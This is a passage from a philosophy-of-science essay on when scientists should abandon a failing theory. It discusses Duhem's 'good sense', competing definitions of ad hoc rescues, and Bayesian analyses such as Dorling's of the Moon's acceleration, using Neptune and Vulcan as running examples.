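Branahl gives two main reasons for the new category. Lakatos's two labels leave some programmes out, because a programme with no new evidence is moving neither forwards nor backwards. The label "degenerating" also damages a programme's reputation and drives researchers away, even when they have done nothing wrong. Branahl writes that "Feyerabend wins" if anyone fixes a number of years for the first condition, so he relies on each discipline's rough sense of how long is too long.

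The first condition therefore lets the people with most to lose from a harsh answer decide Feyerabend's question. The third condition is even harder to apply, because researchers must know that the problem is well posed and the methods are sound, which is usually what critics dispute. Branahl accepts that people often recognise a pseudo-problem only in retrospect. He cites large budgets and thousands of active researchers as evidence for the fourth condition, but a degenerating programme can have both.

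His practical advice also depends on who is asking. Researchers in a stagnant programme may carry on, or at least pause without disgrace. Those who pay for very large projects might "watch and wait" until the field shows signs of progress. Waiting is sensible when a cheaper experiment or a new idea could produce those signs. But if only an expensive machine can produce them, funders who wait for them before building it will wait indefinitely.

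The category is still useful for reading a record. In the calculation above, a year without success lowers the odds only if someone could have succeeded that year. When nobody has an instrument good enough to test a prediction, the lack of confirmation isn't evidence against it. Seventeenth-century Copernicans could say this truthfully about the parallax of the stars, and in 1910 Seeliger could have said much the same about the mass of his dust. Only the Copernicans turned out to be right. Someone who has to decide now can conclude from a correct diagnosis of stagnation that the odds are about what they were when testing stopped, but can't tell from it what those odds were.

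## Duhem's good sense and attempts to spell it out

More than sixty years before Feyerabend asked Lakatos how long a scientist may wait before abandoning a failing theory, Duhem had concluded that no rule could determine this. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, he compares a physicist whose theory has failed a test to a doctor. A watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel, but a doctor can't dissect the patient and has to infer the fault from symptoms that affect the whole body.

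Duhem imagines two physicists who face the same failed prediction. One keeps the basic hypotheses and restores agreement by adding corrections and possible causes of error, while the other changes one of them. If both end up agreeing with experiment, neither can condemn the other on logical grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem* contrasts him on this point with the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who held that we can keep any statement if we change enough of the others. Duhem made a weaker claim, which he restricted to physics, and didn't say that both physicists would always succeed.

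Duhem still thought that one of the two physicists might be unreasonable. He considered it hasty to overturn a large and successful theory when a small correction would do, and childish to keep propping up a theory that is failing everywhere. He called the ability to tell these situations apart "good sense".

### Biot and the speed of light in water

Duhem's main example is the theory that light consists of tiny, fast projectiles. In Newton's version, water attracts the projectiles as they approach it. The pull speeds them up in the direction of the water but doesn't change their speed along the surface. If a ray makes an angle i with the perpendicular in air and r in water, then

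v(air) × sin i = v(water) × sin r.

The refractive index, sin i / sin r, therefore equals the speed in water divided by the speed in air. For water it is about 1.33, so light should travel a third faster in water than in air. In the wave theory the ratio is inverted, and light should travel a quarter slower in water. François Arago suggested comparing the two speeds, and in 1850 Léon Foucault did so and found that light was slower in water.

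Arago thought that such a result would refute the projectile theory for good. Duhem replied that it counted only against Newton's assumptions as a whole, including those about how water acts on the projectiles. He believed that physicists could have built a projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had cared to. His caution looks sensible now, since Einstein proposed in 1905 that light consists of separate packets of energy, although these differ greatly from Newton's projectiles.

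Jean-Baptiste Biot had defended the projectile theory for decades by adding corrections and extra hypotheses, while Fresnel kept producing experiments that favoured waves. On Duhem's account, Biot gave up after Foucault's experiment. He was not logically required to, but he would have lacked good sense if he had held out longer.

Biot is an odd example of good judgement, because he was so late. Worrall places the change to the wave theory in the early 19th century, and by 1850 Fresnel had been dead for 23 years. Biot was one of the last opponents to stop arguing, so the timing of his surrender doesn't show when a sensible physicist should have changed sides.

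### How long good sense can take

Duhem admits that the reasons of good sense are vague and that people don't all see them at the same time. This can lead to long quarrels in which each side claims good sense and finds the other's reasons inadequate. He says one side's case eventually becomes so clear that the other gives up, but he doesn't say how long this should take.

Scientists can take a very long time to give up a hypothesis. For thousands of years people were certain that light travels in straight lines through a uniform medium, and surveyors and carpenters still rely on this. In a book published in 1665, Francesco Grimaldi described how light spreads slightly at the edges of shadows. Duhem says physicists blamed this on various causes of error until they tired of doing so and rebuilt optics on a new basis. Most did not make this change until the early 19th century.

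Duhem thought that physicists could shorten such delays by being more impartial, since vanity makes them too kind to their own theories and too harsh on other people's. He had some experience of this as a student, when he submitted a doctoral thesis that refuted a principle favored by Marcellin Berthelot, a powerful chemist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a panel chaired by a friend of Berthelot's rejected the thesis. Berthelot supposedly said that Duhem would never teach in Paris, and he never did.

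Duhem's own good sense was not a reliable guide either. He wanted to derive all of physics and chemistry from thermodynamics, and published the mature version of this programme in 1911. By Lakatos's account, the kinetic theory had already overtaken the purely thermodynamic approach in 1905.

### What philosophers think good sense is

In 2007 the philosopher David Stump proposed that good sense consists of intellectual virtues, such as impartiality and courage. On Stump's view, as Bhakthavatsalam (2017) summarises it in *Duhemian Good Sense and Agent Reliabilism*, good sense is a source of justified beliefs about which theory to choose. Colleagues can often tell who is impartial before they know who is right, so on this reading they could recognise good sense while a rescue is still under way.

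However, impartial people can disagree. Ivanova (2014) argues in *Is There a Place for Epistemic Virtues in Theory Choice?* that appealing to virtues doesn't single out one scientist over another who defends a different theory. A similar difficulty arises with Le Verrier, who proposed both Neptune and Vulcan. In September 1859 he was about as careful as he had been in 1846, and he raised the main objection to a single planet himself. Virtue isn't necessary for being right, either. Peters was far from impartial about Watson, but his argument against Watson's sightings was good.

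Ivanova challenged Stump's reading in 2010, arguing that Duhem appealed to good sense to explain, after the event, how scientists chose a theory, and not to justify their choice. If she is right, nobody can use good sense to judge a rescue while it is happening. The story of Biot fits her reading, since Duhem credits him with good sense for joining the winning side. But Duhem also urges physicists to cultivate good sense so that they reach decisions sooner, which would be pointless if good sense only described how disputes end. I think he meant it as a guide, even though his example doesn't show anyone using it as one.

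Ian James Kidd replied to Ivanova in 2011. He distinguished virtues that reliably lead to true beliefs from those that make someone a responsible inquirer, and argued that Duhem had the second kind in mind, especially humility. We can recognise humility early, but doing so doesn't help us choose which rescue to back. More humility might have stopped Le Verrier from trusting Lescarbault so readily. But in 1834 Airy was humble about what astronomers could calculate, and he concluded that they would need centuries of data to find a planet beyond Uranus. Abrol Fairweather, also replying to Ivanova in 2011, proposed a hybrid of Stump's and Ivanova's views. It can help us judge a rescue in advance only to the extent that Stump's half is correct.

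Bhakthavatsalam rejects Ivanova's reading and sees no need for a hybrid. She thinks Duhem fits best with agent reliabilism, the view that a belief has good standing when it comes from a reliable ability that belongs to the person's character. This suggests testing people's judgement by how often they were right in the past. But the test needs many cases. A person who guesses between two equally likely outcomes will get at least seven out of ten right about 17 per cent of the time, and few scientists judge ten major rescues in a career. In 1859 Le Verrier's record on unseen planets was one success out of one.

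Other accounts look beyond the individual scientist. In *Theory Choice, Good Sense and Social Consensus*, Ivanova and Paternotte (2013) see good sense as promoting agreement among scientists. Agreement is easy to observe at the time, but scientists at first tended to agree that an unseen body explained Mercury's orbit, just as they had for Uranus's.

Shaw, in *Duhem on Good Sense and Theory Pursuit*, argues that good sense helps scientists decide which theories to pursue and plays no part in choosing between theories. People can make decisions about pursuit well before they know the outcome. On this reading, an astronomer with good sense could have supported both searches, because looking for Vulcan required few resources. The reading is harder to reconcile with Duhem's own heading, where he calls good sense the judge of hypotheses that "ought to be abandoned".

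### Independent support

Good sense is hard to define, so it might be better to list the signs of a bad rescue. The most popular proposal is that a rescue is ad hoc if its only support is the anomaly that prompted it. This is stricter than Popper's rule, which required only that the rescue be independently testable.

Worrall gives a clear example from pseudo-science. Immanuel Velikovsky claimed that Venus began as a comet whose close approaches to the Earth caused disasters such as the fall of the walls of Jericho. Several cultures that kept good records at the time don't mention these disasters. Velikovsky replied that the events had been so traumatic that these cultures had forgotten them, but he had no other evidence of amnesia in any of the cultures.

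Even the epicycle, the standard example of an ad hoc device, has some independent support. It implies that a planet is closest to the Earth in the middle of its backward motion, so the planet should look brightest then, and it does. Worrall concludes that we should stop sorting rescues into good and bad and instead ask how much support each one adds.

Neptune had almost no independent support when Le Verrier and Adams calculated its position. It gained plenty when astronomers saw it on the night of 23 September 1846, but by then nobody needed help in judging the hypothesis. Vulcan had no independent support in September 1859 and seemed to gain some a few months later, when Le Verrier accepted Lescarbault's reported sighting. Someone who trusted that report in January 1860 would have judged Vulcan better supported than Neptune had been in August 1846.

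Worrall thinks Le Verrier's proposals about Uranus and Mercury were equally good when he made them, and differ only in whether their predictions came true. This slightly overstates their similarity, because Le Verrier had convinced Airy that his planet also explained the errors in Uranus's distance from the Sun, and he had no comparable second success with Mercury. If independent support comes in degrees, the Neptune proposal had slightly more of it.

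Scott (2011), in *Moving Too Fast*, objects that we can make any hypothesis look testable. If we believe that the Earth is round, we must also believe the statement "either there is no Vulcan or the Earth is round", which follows from it. Together with the hypothesis that Vulcan exists, this statement implies that the Earth is round. The hypothesis therefore appears to yield a correct prediction, although the shape of the Earth has nothing to do with Vulcan.

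The trick shows that "testable" needs a more careful definition, but it wouldn't fool an astronomer. We believe the combined statement only because we already believe that the Earth is round, so the prediction adds nothing. Scott gives much the same reply to a similar trick used against her own definition.

### Coherence with the theory or with background knowledge

Schindler, in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, argues that defining "ad hoc" as lacking independent support misses what scientists mean by the term. His best example is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how elementary particles get their mass. Physicists called it ad hoc because so many of its features seemed arbitrary. For instance, it required two quantities to match to about one part in 10³⁴ for no known reason. The discovery of the Higgs particle in 2012 gave it excellent independent support, but the arbitrary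 features remained.

He proposes that a rescue is ad hoc if neither the theory nor accepted background theories give a good reason to believe it. A good reason might be a deduction, an explanation or an argument that excludes the alternatives, and the theory that supplies it must have evidence of its own.

He illustrates this with Mercury and Venus, which never appear more than about 28 and 47 degrees from the Sun. Ptolemy could reproduce these limits only by stipulating that the centres of the planets' epicycles always lie on the line from the Earth to the Sun. Nothing else in his system explained this alignment. In Copernicus's system, both planets have smaller orbits than the Earth, so they can't appear far from the Sun.

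Schindler concludes that the Neptune hypothesis was never ad hoc, because Newton's mechanics gave astronomers a good reason to believe in another planet once they knew that Uranus was straying from its predicted orbit. By the same reasoning, the Vulcan hypothesis wasn't ad hoc either, because astronomers knew that Mercury was straying too. Schindler allows for degrees of coherence, which might favour Neptune very slightly, since Bode's law, though of doubtful value, suggested a distance for the next planet.

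Schindler's treatment of the missing stellar parallax is also hard to reconcile with his verdict on Neptune. He calls Copernicus's claim that the stars are very distant ad hoc because it clashed with the background theories of the time. Yet Copernicus's theory, together with the absence of any visible shift, gave an excellent reason to believe the claim, just as Newton's theory supported Neptune. Schindler's definition requires a reason from only one of the two sources. If he counts the clash as decisive, a rescue that turned out to be true would have been ad hoc by his definition.

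Lakatos distinguished three senses of "ad hoc", which Schindler mentions in a footnote. A change is ad hoc if it makes no new predictions, if none of its new predictions has been confirmed, or if it doesn't fit the programme's own plan for developing the theory. None of these senses separates Neptune from Vulcan at the time Le Verrier proposed them. Both hypotheses made new predictions, neither had a confirmed one, and both followed the usual Newtonian practice of looking for another body.

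### Scott's question about the alternatives

Scott thinks ad hoc rescues are flawed because the choice of rescue is arbitrary. In the 1660s Franciscus Linus, who believed that a vacuum was impossible, explained the apparently empty space above the mercury in a sealed tube by saying that an invisible substance filled it and held up the mercury. Scott points out that Linus could equally have said that the glass had tiny holes or that the mercury gave off a vapour. Linus had no reason to prefer any one of these explanations.

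Her definition turns this into a procedure:

1. List the theory's core, its auxiliary hypotheses and the new evidence.
2. Cross off every group of auxiliaries that together conflict with the core and the evidence.
3. Cross off any others that conflict with the proposed rescue.
4. Check whether what remains entails the rescue, or entails that it is highly probable. If it does neither, accepting the rescue is ad hoc.

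The definition applies only to accepting a rescue. Scott does not object when scientists treat an ad hoc hypothesis as a possibility and try to test it.

It isn't meant to identify true theories either. Alexander du Toit tried to save the theory of continental drift by proposing that radioactive heat melted the ocean floor at the edges of the continents. Scott calls this ad hoc, because hardly anyone knew anything about the ocean floor, but geologists later accepted a version of the theory. Some believers in the Bible's chronology explained very old human fossils as the remains of human-like animals without souls. Scott says their other beliefs left them no alternative, so the rescue wasn't ad hoc, though she thinks the theory itself should be abandoned.

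Scott says that neither Neptune nor Vulcan was ad hoc, because the evidence and the background entailed both. I don't think her procedure gives that result. The auxiliary hypotheses about Uranus, from the number of planets to the reliability of the telescopes, conflict with the observations only when taken together, and Scott insists that we cross off the whole group rather than pick one member. What remains doesn't entail a new planet, since a fluid that slowed Uranus down would explain the observations just as well.

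We can reach her verdict on Neptune only if we add what astronomers had learned about the alternatives. By 1846 they had good reasons to reject the fluid, the comet and the massive moon. If they also took Newton's law for granted, an unseen planet was nearly the only explanation left.

The same question has a different answer for Mercury. In 1859 Le Verrier could exclude a heavier Venus, but he couldn't exclude a ring of small bodies, which he preferred to a single planet. No one had yet excluded a slightly flattened Sun either. Accepting a single planet was therefore arbitrary in Scott's sense, though she says otherwise. Of these proposals, hers separates the two cases best, if we apply it to the explanations still open at the time.

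| Test | Planet beyond Uranus, August 1846 | Single planet inside Mercury's orbit, September 1859 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent support | A little, from Uranus's distance from the Sun | None |
| Schindler's coherence | Not ad hoc | Not ad hoc, by the same reasoning |
| Scott's own verdict | Not ad hoc | Not ad hoc |
| Scott's question, with the evidence about alternatives added | Few alternatives left if Newton's law holds | Ad hoc, because a ring or a flattened Sun would also do |

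Scott adds that a choice can be arbitrary even when the scientist has thought of no alternative. That seems right, but it means scientists can fail her test without any way of knowing.

### What logic leaves out

Logic alone doesn't determine which assumption to blame, so every workable way of assigning blame also uses information about the particular case. For Uranus, this included how little anyone had searched for faint planets, and for Mercury, the independent evidence for the mass of Venus.

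This makes it easier to say whether scientists could have made a judgement in time, because we can look up when each piece of information became available. It also gives a reason to prefer some solutions to others. Le Verrier's opponents could check his figure for the mass of Venus, but Biot and Fresnel could not settle their dispute by each claiming to have good sense. Even so, two astronomers with the same information could disagree about how much an unsuccessful search near the Sun should count against a planet, and none of these definitions would resolve their disagreement.

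## Probability models of where the blame belongs

Two astronomers who disagree about how much an unsuccessful search counts against a theory can at least express their disagreement in numbers. Each can state how probable the theory and its auxiliary hypotheses seemed before the anomaly, and how probable the anomaly would be if one or the other were false. They can then use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, to calculate how probable each hypothesis should be afterwards. Some Bayesians, philosophers who think scientists should reason this way, claim that the rule solves Duhem's problem.

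### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds on a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. For a theory T and a piece of evidence E, the rule is

odds on T after E = odds on T before E × P(E | T) / P(E | not T).

P(E | T) is the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. If a result is three times as probable when the theory is false as when it is true, odds of 9 to 1 in the theory's favor fall to 3 to 1, so its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.75.

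The probability of E also depends on the auxiliary hypothesis A. If T and A are independent, we can average over the two possibilities for A:

P(E | T) = P(E | T and A) × P(A) + P(E | T and not A) × P(not A).

The same formula works with "not T" in place of T. When T and A together rule out the observation, the first term is zero, and the result depends on how well the remaining combinations explain it.

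### The Moon's long-term acceleration

The philosopher Jon Dorling applied the rule to a historical case in 1979 and examined his calculation more closely three years later in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling 1982). According to that paper, astronomers knew that the Moon was very gradually speeding up, and they regarded it as a great triumph when Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this. Adams, who had earlier predicted Neptune, then found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics. The corrected calculation no longer matched the observations, but astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment.

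Dorling considers this case almost a controlled experiment, because the same observations counted first for the theory and then against it. Astronomers blamed the assumption that nothing noticeably affects the Earth's rotation. The tides slow that rotation, and because astronomers still used it as their clock, the Moon would seem to speed up. Dorling's auxiliary hypothesis is that tidal friction and similar influences, such as steady winds and the growth of mountains, changed the Moon's apparent acceleration by no more than about 10 per cent.

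He guesses that a typical astronomer of the mid-19th century would have given Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary hypothesis 0.6. He then estimates how probable the observed acceleration was in each of four situations:

1. If both hypotheses were true, the acceleration could not have the observed value.
2. If Newton was right but something was slowing the Earth, the size of the effect was anyone's guess. Dorling allows one chance in 20 that it would have the right sign and be accurate to 10 per cent.
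3. If Newton was wrong and something was slowing the Earth, the chance was the same, because the unknown influence would swamp any difference between the theories.
4. If Newton was wrong and nothing was slowing the Earth, a rival theory had to produce the acceleration by itself. Dorling assigns 2 per cent of the rivals' total probability to theories that could produce an effect of roughly this size. These also had one chance in 20 of getting the figure right, which makes one in 1,000 overall.

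Multiplying each situation's starting probability by the probability of the observation, and then dividing by the total, gives the last column of the table.

| Situation | Probability before | Probability of the observed acceleration | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton right, tidal friction negligible | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Newton right, tidal friction matters | 0.36 | 1/20 | 0.018 | 0.897 |
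| Newton wrong, tidal friction matters | 0.04 | 1/20 | 0.002 | 0.100 |
| Newton wrong, tidal friction negligible | 0.06 | 1/1,000 | 0.00006 | 0.003 |

The probability of Newton's theory falls only from 0.9 to 0.897, while that of the auxiliary hypothesis falls from 0.6 to 0.003. An astronomer who started with these beliefs would have been right to remain confident in Newton's theory after Adams's correction.

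The factor of 1/20 cancels because it appears in every row that survives, so a much vaguer observation would give the same answer. Precision matters, however, when a prediction succeeds. Dorling estimates that if Laplace had been right, the close match would have multiplied the odds on Newton's theory by about 20. Adams's correction reduced those odds by only 3 per cent.

### How well the rivals explain the anomaly

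Dorling first thought that Newton's theory escaped because it had started out more probable than the auxiliary hypothesis. His second paper shows that this matters much less than he had supposed. Let r be the share of the rivals' probability that belongs to theories which can explain the anomaly while keeping the auxiliary hypothesis. The calculation then reduces to two formulas:

odds on T after = odds on T before / (1 + r × odds on A before)

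odds on A after = r × P(not T) × odds on A before

In the Moon's case r is 0.02. The next table varies the starting probabilities and also shows the results if r were 1, meaning that every rival explained the anomaly. Each cell gives the later probability of the theory, then that of the auxiliary hypothesis.

| Starting probabilities | 2% of rivals' probability explains the anomaly | All of it does |
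|---|---|---|
| Theory 0.9, auxiliary 0.6 | 0.897 and 0.003 | 0.78 and 0.13 |
| Theory 0.9, auxiliary 0.99 | 0.75 and 0.165 | 0.08 and 0.91 |
| Theory 0.6, auxiliary 0.9 | 0.56 and 0.067 | 0.13 and 0.78 |

In the last row, the auxiliary hypothesis starts out much more probable than the theory. It still takes nearly all the blame if hardly any rival can explain the anomaly, but the theory does if every rival can. The less probable assumption therefore takes most of the blame in the right-hand column but not in the middle one, although one might expect it to do so in both.

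Dorling's figure of 2 per cent is his estimate of how an astronomer would have spread belief over Newton's rivals, including unknown ones, and he supports it with physics. In most of the serious alternatives, forces depended only on distance, and the equations worked equally well forwards and backwards in time. Such theories can't produce a steady long-term acceleration any better than Newton's can. A theory in which gravity takes time to travel could produce one, but Laplace had shown that an appealing class of these gave far too large an effect unless gravity moved enormously faster than light.

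Dorling thinks the social sciences are different because it is usually easy to find a plausible rival theory that predicts the embarrassing result. Marx expected workers' living standards to decline under capitalism. By Dorling's reading of the data they rose, as almost any other theory would have predicted, so explaining the failure away did little to keep Marx's theory credible. This gives some support to Popper's complaint about Marxists, but the problem was that competing theories needed no rescue, rather than that Marxists rescued theirs.

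A failed prediction can even make a theory more probable. The Einstein–de Haas experiment tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny electric currents circulating inside matter. The result had the expected form but differed from the prediction by a factor of two, and nobody could find a mistake in the simple calculation or think of a disturbance that would explain the discrepancy. Physicists still counted the experiment in the theory's favour. Suppose the odds against an unknown extra cause were 1,000 to 1, the result was quite likely given both the currents and such a cause, and its chance without the currents was one in 100,000. The experiment should then have raised the odds on the theory about a hundredfold. Relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the missing factor.

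The theory gained support only because its near miss was so improbable on every other view. Most other wrong answers would have counted against it, so physicists could not have treated just any result as a success.

### Strevens's formula

In 2001 the philosopher Michael Strevens proposed a simpler model. It covers cases in which the evidence bears on the theory and the auxiliary hypothesis only by showing that they aren't both true. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, a psychologist's review of how people protect their beliefs, gives the formula. When T and A are independent it becomes

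P(T after) = P(T) × (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(T) × P(A)).

With Dorling's starting probabilities, the theory's new probability is 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.46, or about 0.78. Swapping T and A gives 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.46, or about 0.13, for the auxiliary hypothesis. The theory therefore loses much more probability than in Dorling's calculation, and the auxiliary hypothesis loses much less.

These figures match those in the top right-hand cell of the table above because Strevens's model removes the possibility that both hypotheses are true and leaves the relative probabilities of the other three combinations unchanged. That is appropriate if the evidence is equally probable under all three, meaning that r is 1. Dorling derives equivalent formulas for crucial experiments, where the theory's main rival predicts the result. In the Moon's case r was 0.02, so the observation both refuted the conjunction of the two hypotheses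 and counted against the combination in which Newton was wrong and tidal friction was negligible. That combination made the observed acceleration fifty times less probable than the other two did.

In 2005 the philosophers Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected that Strevens's assumption is far stronger than it looks and oversimplifies Duhem's problem. Strevens replied that they had misread his central claim. He meant the formula to capture only the effect the evidence has by refuting the conjunction, though the evidence may also affect either hypothesis in other ways.

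The reply protects the formula but makes it less useful for deciding what to believe now, which depends on the whole effect of the evidence. In the Moon example, the part of that effect that Strevens sets aside raises the probability of Newton's theory from 0.78 back to 0.897. Gershman thinks cases where the evidence does more than refute the conjunction are probably rare, but Dorling's examples suggest they are common in physics, where rival theories often face the same difficulty.

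Gershman also uses the approach to argue that "ad hoc" is just a label for a hypothesis that fits the anomaly well but was improbable beforehand. In the probability calculus, a hypothesis has only a prior probability and a degree of fit with the evidence, so nothing else separates a good ad hoc hypothesis from a bad one. This agrees with Worrall's view that support comes in degrees. However, it makes the verdict on an ad hoc hypothesis depend on its prior probability, and the disputes about independent support and coherence were largely about how high that should be.

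### Searches that find nothing

Dorling's calculation stops once astronomers have blamed the auxiliary hypothesis. For Vulcan, the more interesting period came next, when astronomers looked for the unseen cause and didn't find it. The extension below was made for this report. It uses Dorling's numbers for the Moon as an illustration, not as estimates of what anyone believed about Mercury.

Let A now be the hypothesis that no unseen cause is at work. Let m be the share of the hiding room that is left, meaning the probability that the searches so far would have missed the cause if there is one. A search with a 90 per cent chance of finding it leaves m at 0.1. A failed search makes no difference to the combination in which there is nothing to find, so only the two combinations with an unseen cause shrink:

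- theory true, unseen cause: 0.36 × m
- theory false, unseen cause: 0.04 × m
- theory false, no unseen cause: 0.06 × r

The theory's probability is the first of these divided by the sum of all three.

| Hiding room left (m) | Theory's probability if r is 2% | Theory's probability if r is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.897 | 0.887 |
| 50% | 0.895 | 0.874 |
| 10% | 0.874 | 0.783 |
| 1% | 0.692 | 0.360 |
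| 0.1% | 0.225 | 0.056 |

If 2 per cent of the rivals' probability explains the result, as Dorling assumed, a failed search that covers nine-tenths of the hiding room hardly affects the theory. The theory's probability falls below one half only when m is under about 0.4 per cent. If the share is 10 per cent instead, the threshold is about 1.9 per cent. Either way, supporters of a well-established theory can reasonably keep it after many failed searches, but not an unlimited number. Two independent searches that each had a 90 per cent chance of success would leave m at 1 per cent if both failed, and a third such failure would bring it down to 0.1 per cent.

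Two searches for a bright planet near the Sun are not independent tests for dust, and do not square the odds against it, because neither could have found dust. Suppose an astronomer thought at the start that an unseen cause was equally likely to be a single planet or something more diffuse. With r at 2 per cent, the single planet begins with a probability of about 0.5. If a search that would have found the planet nine times in ten, but could not have detected anything diffuse, finds nothing, that probability falls to 0.09. For unseen causes as a whole, however, m is 55 per cent, so the theory stays at about 0.895.

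That is roughly where the search for Vulcan stood by 1880. The calculation also shows why Seeliger's dust was so useful to defenders of Newton's law, since m stays high when no one can test for the unseen cause.

A new rival theory, like failed searches, can bring the old theory to the threshold. In Dorling's model, a rival that can produce the effect at all has one chance in 20 of getting the figure right. A theory with nothing to adjust, such as Einstein's, predicts one figure and gets full credit if that figure is correct. If such a theory held 2 per cent of the rivals' probability before the result, r would in effect be 20 times larger, or 40 per cent. The old theory would then drop below one half once m fell under 7.5 per cent. Searches that had left Newton's law comfortably ahead could therefore become damaging once such a competitor existed, even without new observations.

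The same arithmetic applies when scientists replace one auxiliary hypothesis with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* explains that a new auxiliary can raise the probability of a refuted hypothesis from zero, but that evidence against the new auxiliary may still leave the hypothesis much less probable than a rival.

### Mayo's objection

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks these probability models don't solve Duhem's problem. In *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (1996), she calls Dorling's calculation a "homework problem" in which the student knows which hypothesis scientists blamed and has to find probabilities that justify their choice. If we swap the numbers for the theory and the auxiliary hypothesis throughout, the theory ends with a probability of 0.003 and the auxiliary hypothesis with 0.897. Both results are consistent with Bayes' rule, so in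 her view the original problem returns as the problem of justifying the probabilities.

She also objects to the figure of 0.003. Scientists may have positive grounds for thinking an auxiliary hypothesis false, or merely lack good enough grounds for thinking it true. She thinks the anomaly alone put astronomers in the second position. Nobody had shown that tidal friction was large enough to cause it, so astronomers couldn't yet fairly blame either Newton or the tides. Dorling's astronomer is nevertheless 99.7 per cent sure that something is disturbing the Earth's rotation, mainly because he trusts Newton and can think of few rival theories that would explain the anomaly.

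Mayo proposes instead to test the auxiliary hypothesis separately, by methods that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the theory. She argues for this partly from the eclipse of 1919. At Sobral in Brazil, one telescope gave the bending of starlight that Einstein predicted and another gave a result closer to Newton's. Mayo says that Arthur Eddington, who defended Einstein's prediction, had to show from the data that a distorted mirror had spoiled the second set of photographs. His faith in Einstein did not persuade his opponents, and if anything made them more suspicious.

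Dorling uses the same eclipse as an example of good Bayesian reasoning. Heat could have distorted the larger mirror and shifted the stars' apparent positions from Einstein's predictions towards Newton's. It was hard to think of a fault in the other telescope that would do the opposite, so the combined results strongly favoured Einstein. Dorling adds that nobody had direct evidence of the distortion at the time, whereas Mayo thinks the analysis of the photographs supplied it. But even on Dorling's account, the argument rests on how mirrors behave in the heat, which an astronomer who disliked Einstein's theory could have checked.

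Mayo reports that Bayesians usually reply that she has misunderstood their aim. On their view, scientists already have degrees of belief, the rule shows what follows from them, and being rational means following it. Dorling compares the rule with logic, which shows whether a conclusion follows from its premises but doesn't guarantee that the premises are true. He also argues that people who predictably break the rule can lose money whatever happens. Suppose Tycho thinks his own theory is twice as probable as Copernicus's. He gives a particular observation a probability of 1/4 if his own theory is right and nearly 1 if Copernicus's is. Once he has made the observation, his probability for his own theory should fall from 2/3 to 1/3. If an opponent knows in advance that he will keep it at 2/3, the opponent can arrange three bets that together win $100 from Tycho whatever happens.

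This is a good argument for changing one's mind consistently, but it gives no reason to start with one set of numbers rather than another, which was Mayo's complaint. Dorling's better answer is that his conclusion holds even if the numbers change a lot. He thinks real astronomers' confidence in the auxiliary hypothesis ranged from just under one half to about 0.99, and anywhere in that range that hypothesis gets most of the blame. He defended his value of r, the number that matters most, with facts about rival theories that other people could dispute. Mayo's reversed calculation depends on a different and much less believable set of facts, in which the acceleration was fifty times more probable if Newton was wrong.

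Other philosophers take positions between the two. Mayo reports that John Earman agreed with her that the method doesn't solve Duhem's problem, but thought it represented the problem in an illuminating way. Hartmann defends the Bayesian approach in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science* (2024), but doubts that Lakatos would have been impressed by Dorling's solution. Hartmann thinks the approach is more useful for assessing arguments at the frontier of current science than for reconstructing old ones.

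The two sides differ less in practice than they seem to. In the table of failed searches, the theory's probability falls only when someone investigates the auxiliary hypothesis and reduces m, which is the kind of separate check that Mayo recommends. Her approach has the advantage of giving no verdict when nobody has done that check. But someone who must decide whether to pay for the next search can't wait for the check and needs some estimate of the odds.

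### Using the models before the outcome is known

Anyone can do these calculations during a dispute, since they use only beliefs and evidence available at the time. The calculations also show which disagreements matter. Two astronomers who give the auxiliary hypothesis probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 will reach almost the same conclusion about the Moon. If two others disagree only about r, with one choosing 2 per cent and the other 10, their results will fall on opposite sides of one half when the hiding room is down to 1 per cent. They should therefore argue mainly about which rivals could explain the anomaly and how thoroughly people have searched, and much less about how strongly each believes the theory.

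The models are less help in telling Neptune from Vulcan. Someone who used Dorling's numbers for both planets' anomalies would have been 99.7 per cent sure of an unseen cause each time. Allowing for earlier searches near the Sun makes little difference. An astronomer in 1859 who began 95 per cent sure that nothing was hidden there would, after considering Mercury's motion, have been 96 per cent sure that something was. In the model, the blame falls on the broad assumption that nothing is missing. Comparing two particular rescues requires dividing the unseen cause into a planet, a ring, dust and so on, and giving each its own probability, based on the sort of evidence that astronomers discussed in 1860.

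Mercury also suggests that Dorling's numbers are overconfident. They give a probability of only 0.3 per cent that Newton's law was slightly wrong and nothing important was missing, which turned out to be the case. A low probability was reasonable because the law had survived many other discrepancies. But 0.3 per cent means about one such case in 330, and astronomers had resolved far too few discrepancies to justify that. Raising r to 0.1 makes the probability about one in 70, and raising it to 1 makes it about one in eight.

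Nobody in 1859 could have chosen between these values by listing the known rivals to Newton's law, because r also covers rivals no one had thought of. Mayo quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who called that part of the calculation "utterly intractable" because it would require predicting the future course of science.

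## Theories nobody has thought of yet

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of good rivals to their theories. If he is right, ruling out every known rival to a theory, or to a rescue of one, supports it less than scientists tend to assume.

### Stanford's argument

Scientists often defend a theory by elimination. They list possible explanations, reject those that fit the evidence badly and accept the best of the rest. This works only if the true explanation, or something close to it, is on the list.

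Kyle Stanford's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives reasons to doubt that scientists have usually thought of all the theories their evidence supports well. In field after field, scientists could think of only one or a few theories that fitted the evidence well, and their successors then produced very different ones that the old evidence would have supported just as well. The evidence for Aristotle's mechanics, for example, also supported Descartes's and Newton's, which nobody had yet imagined. Stanford infers that our own best theories probably have such rivals too.

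The paper *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* sets two conditions for a missed theory to count. The evidence of the time must have supported it well, and scientists must later have adopted it. This excludes far-fetched possibilities, such as a demon who feeds us false experiences.

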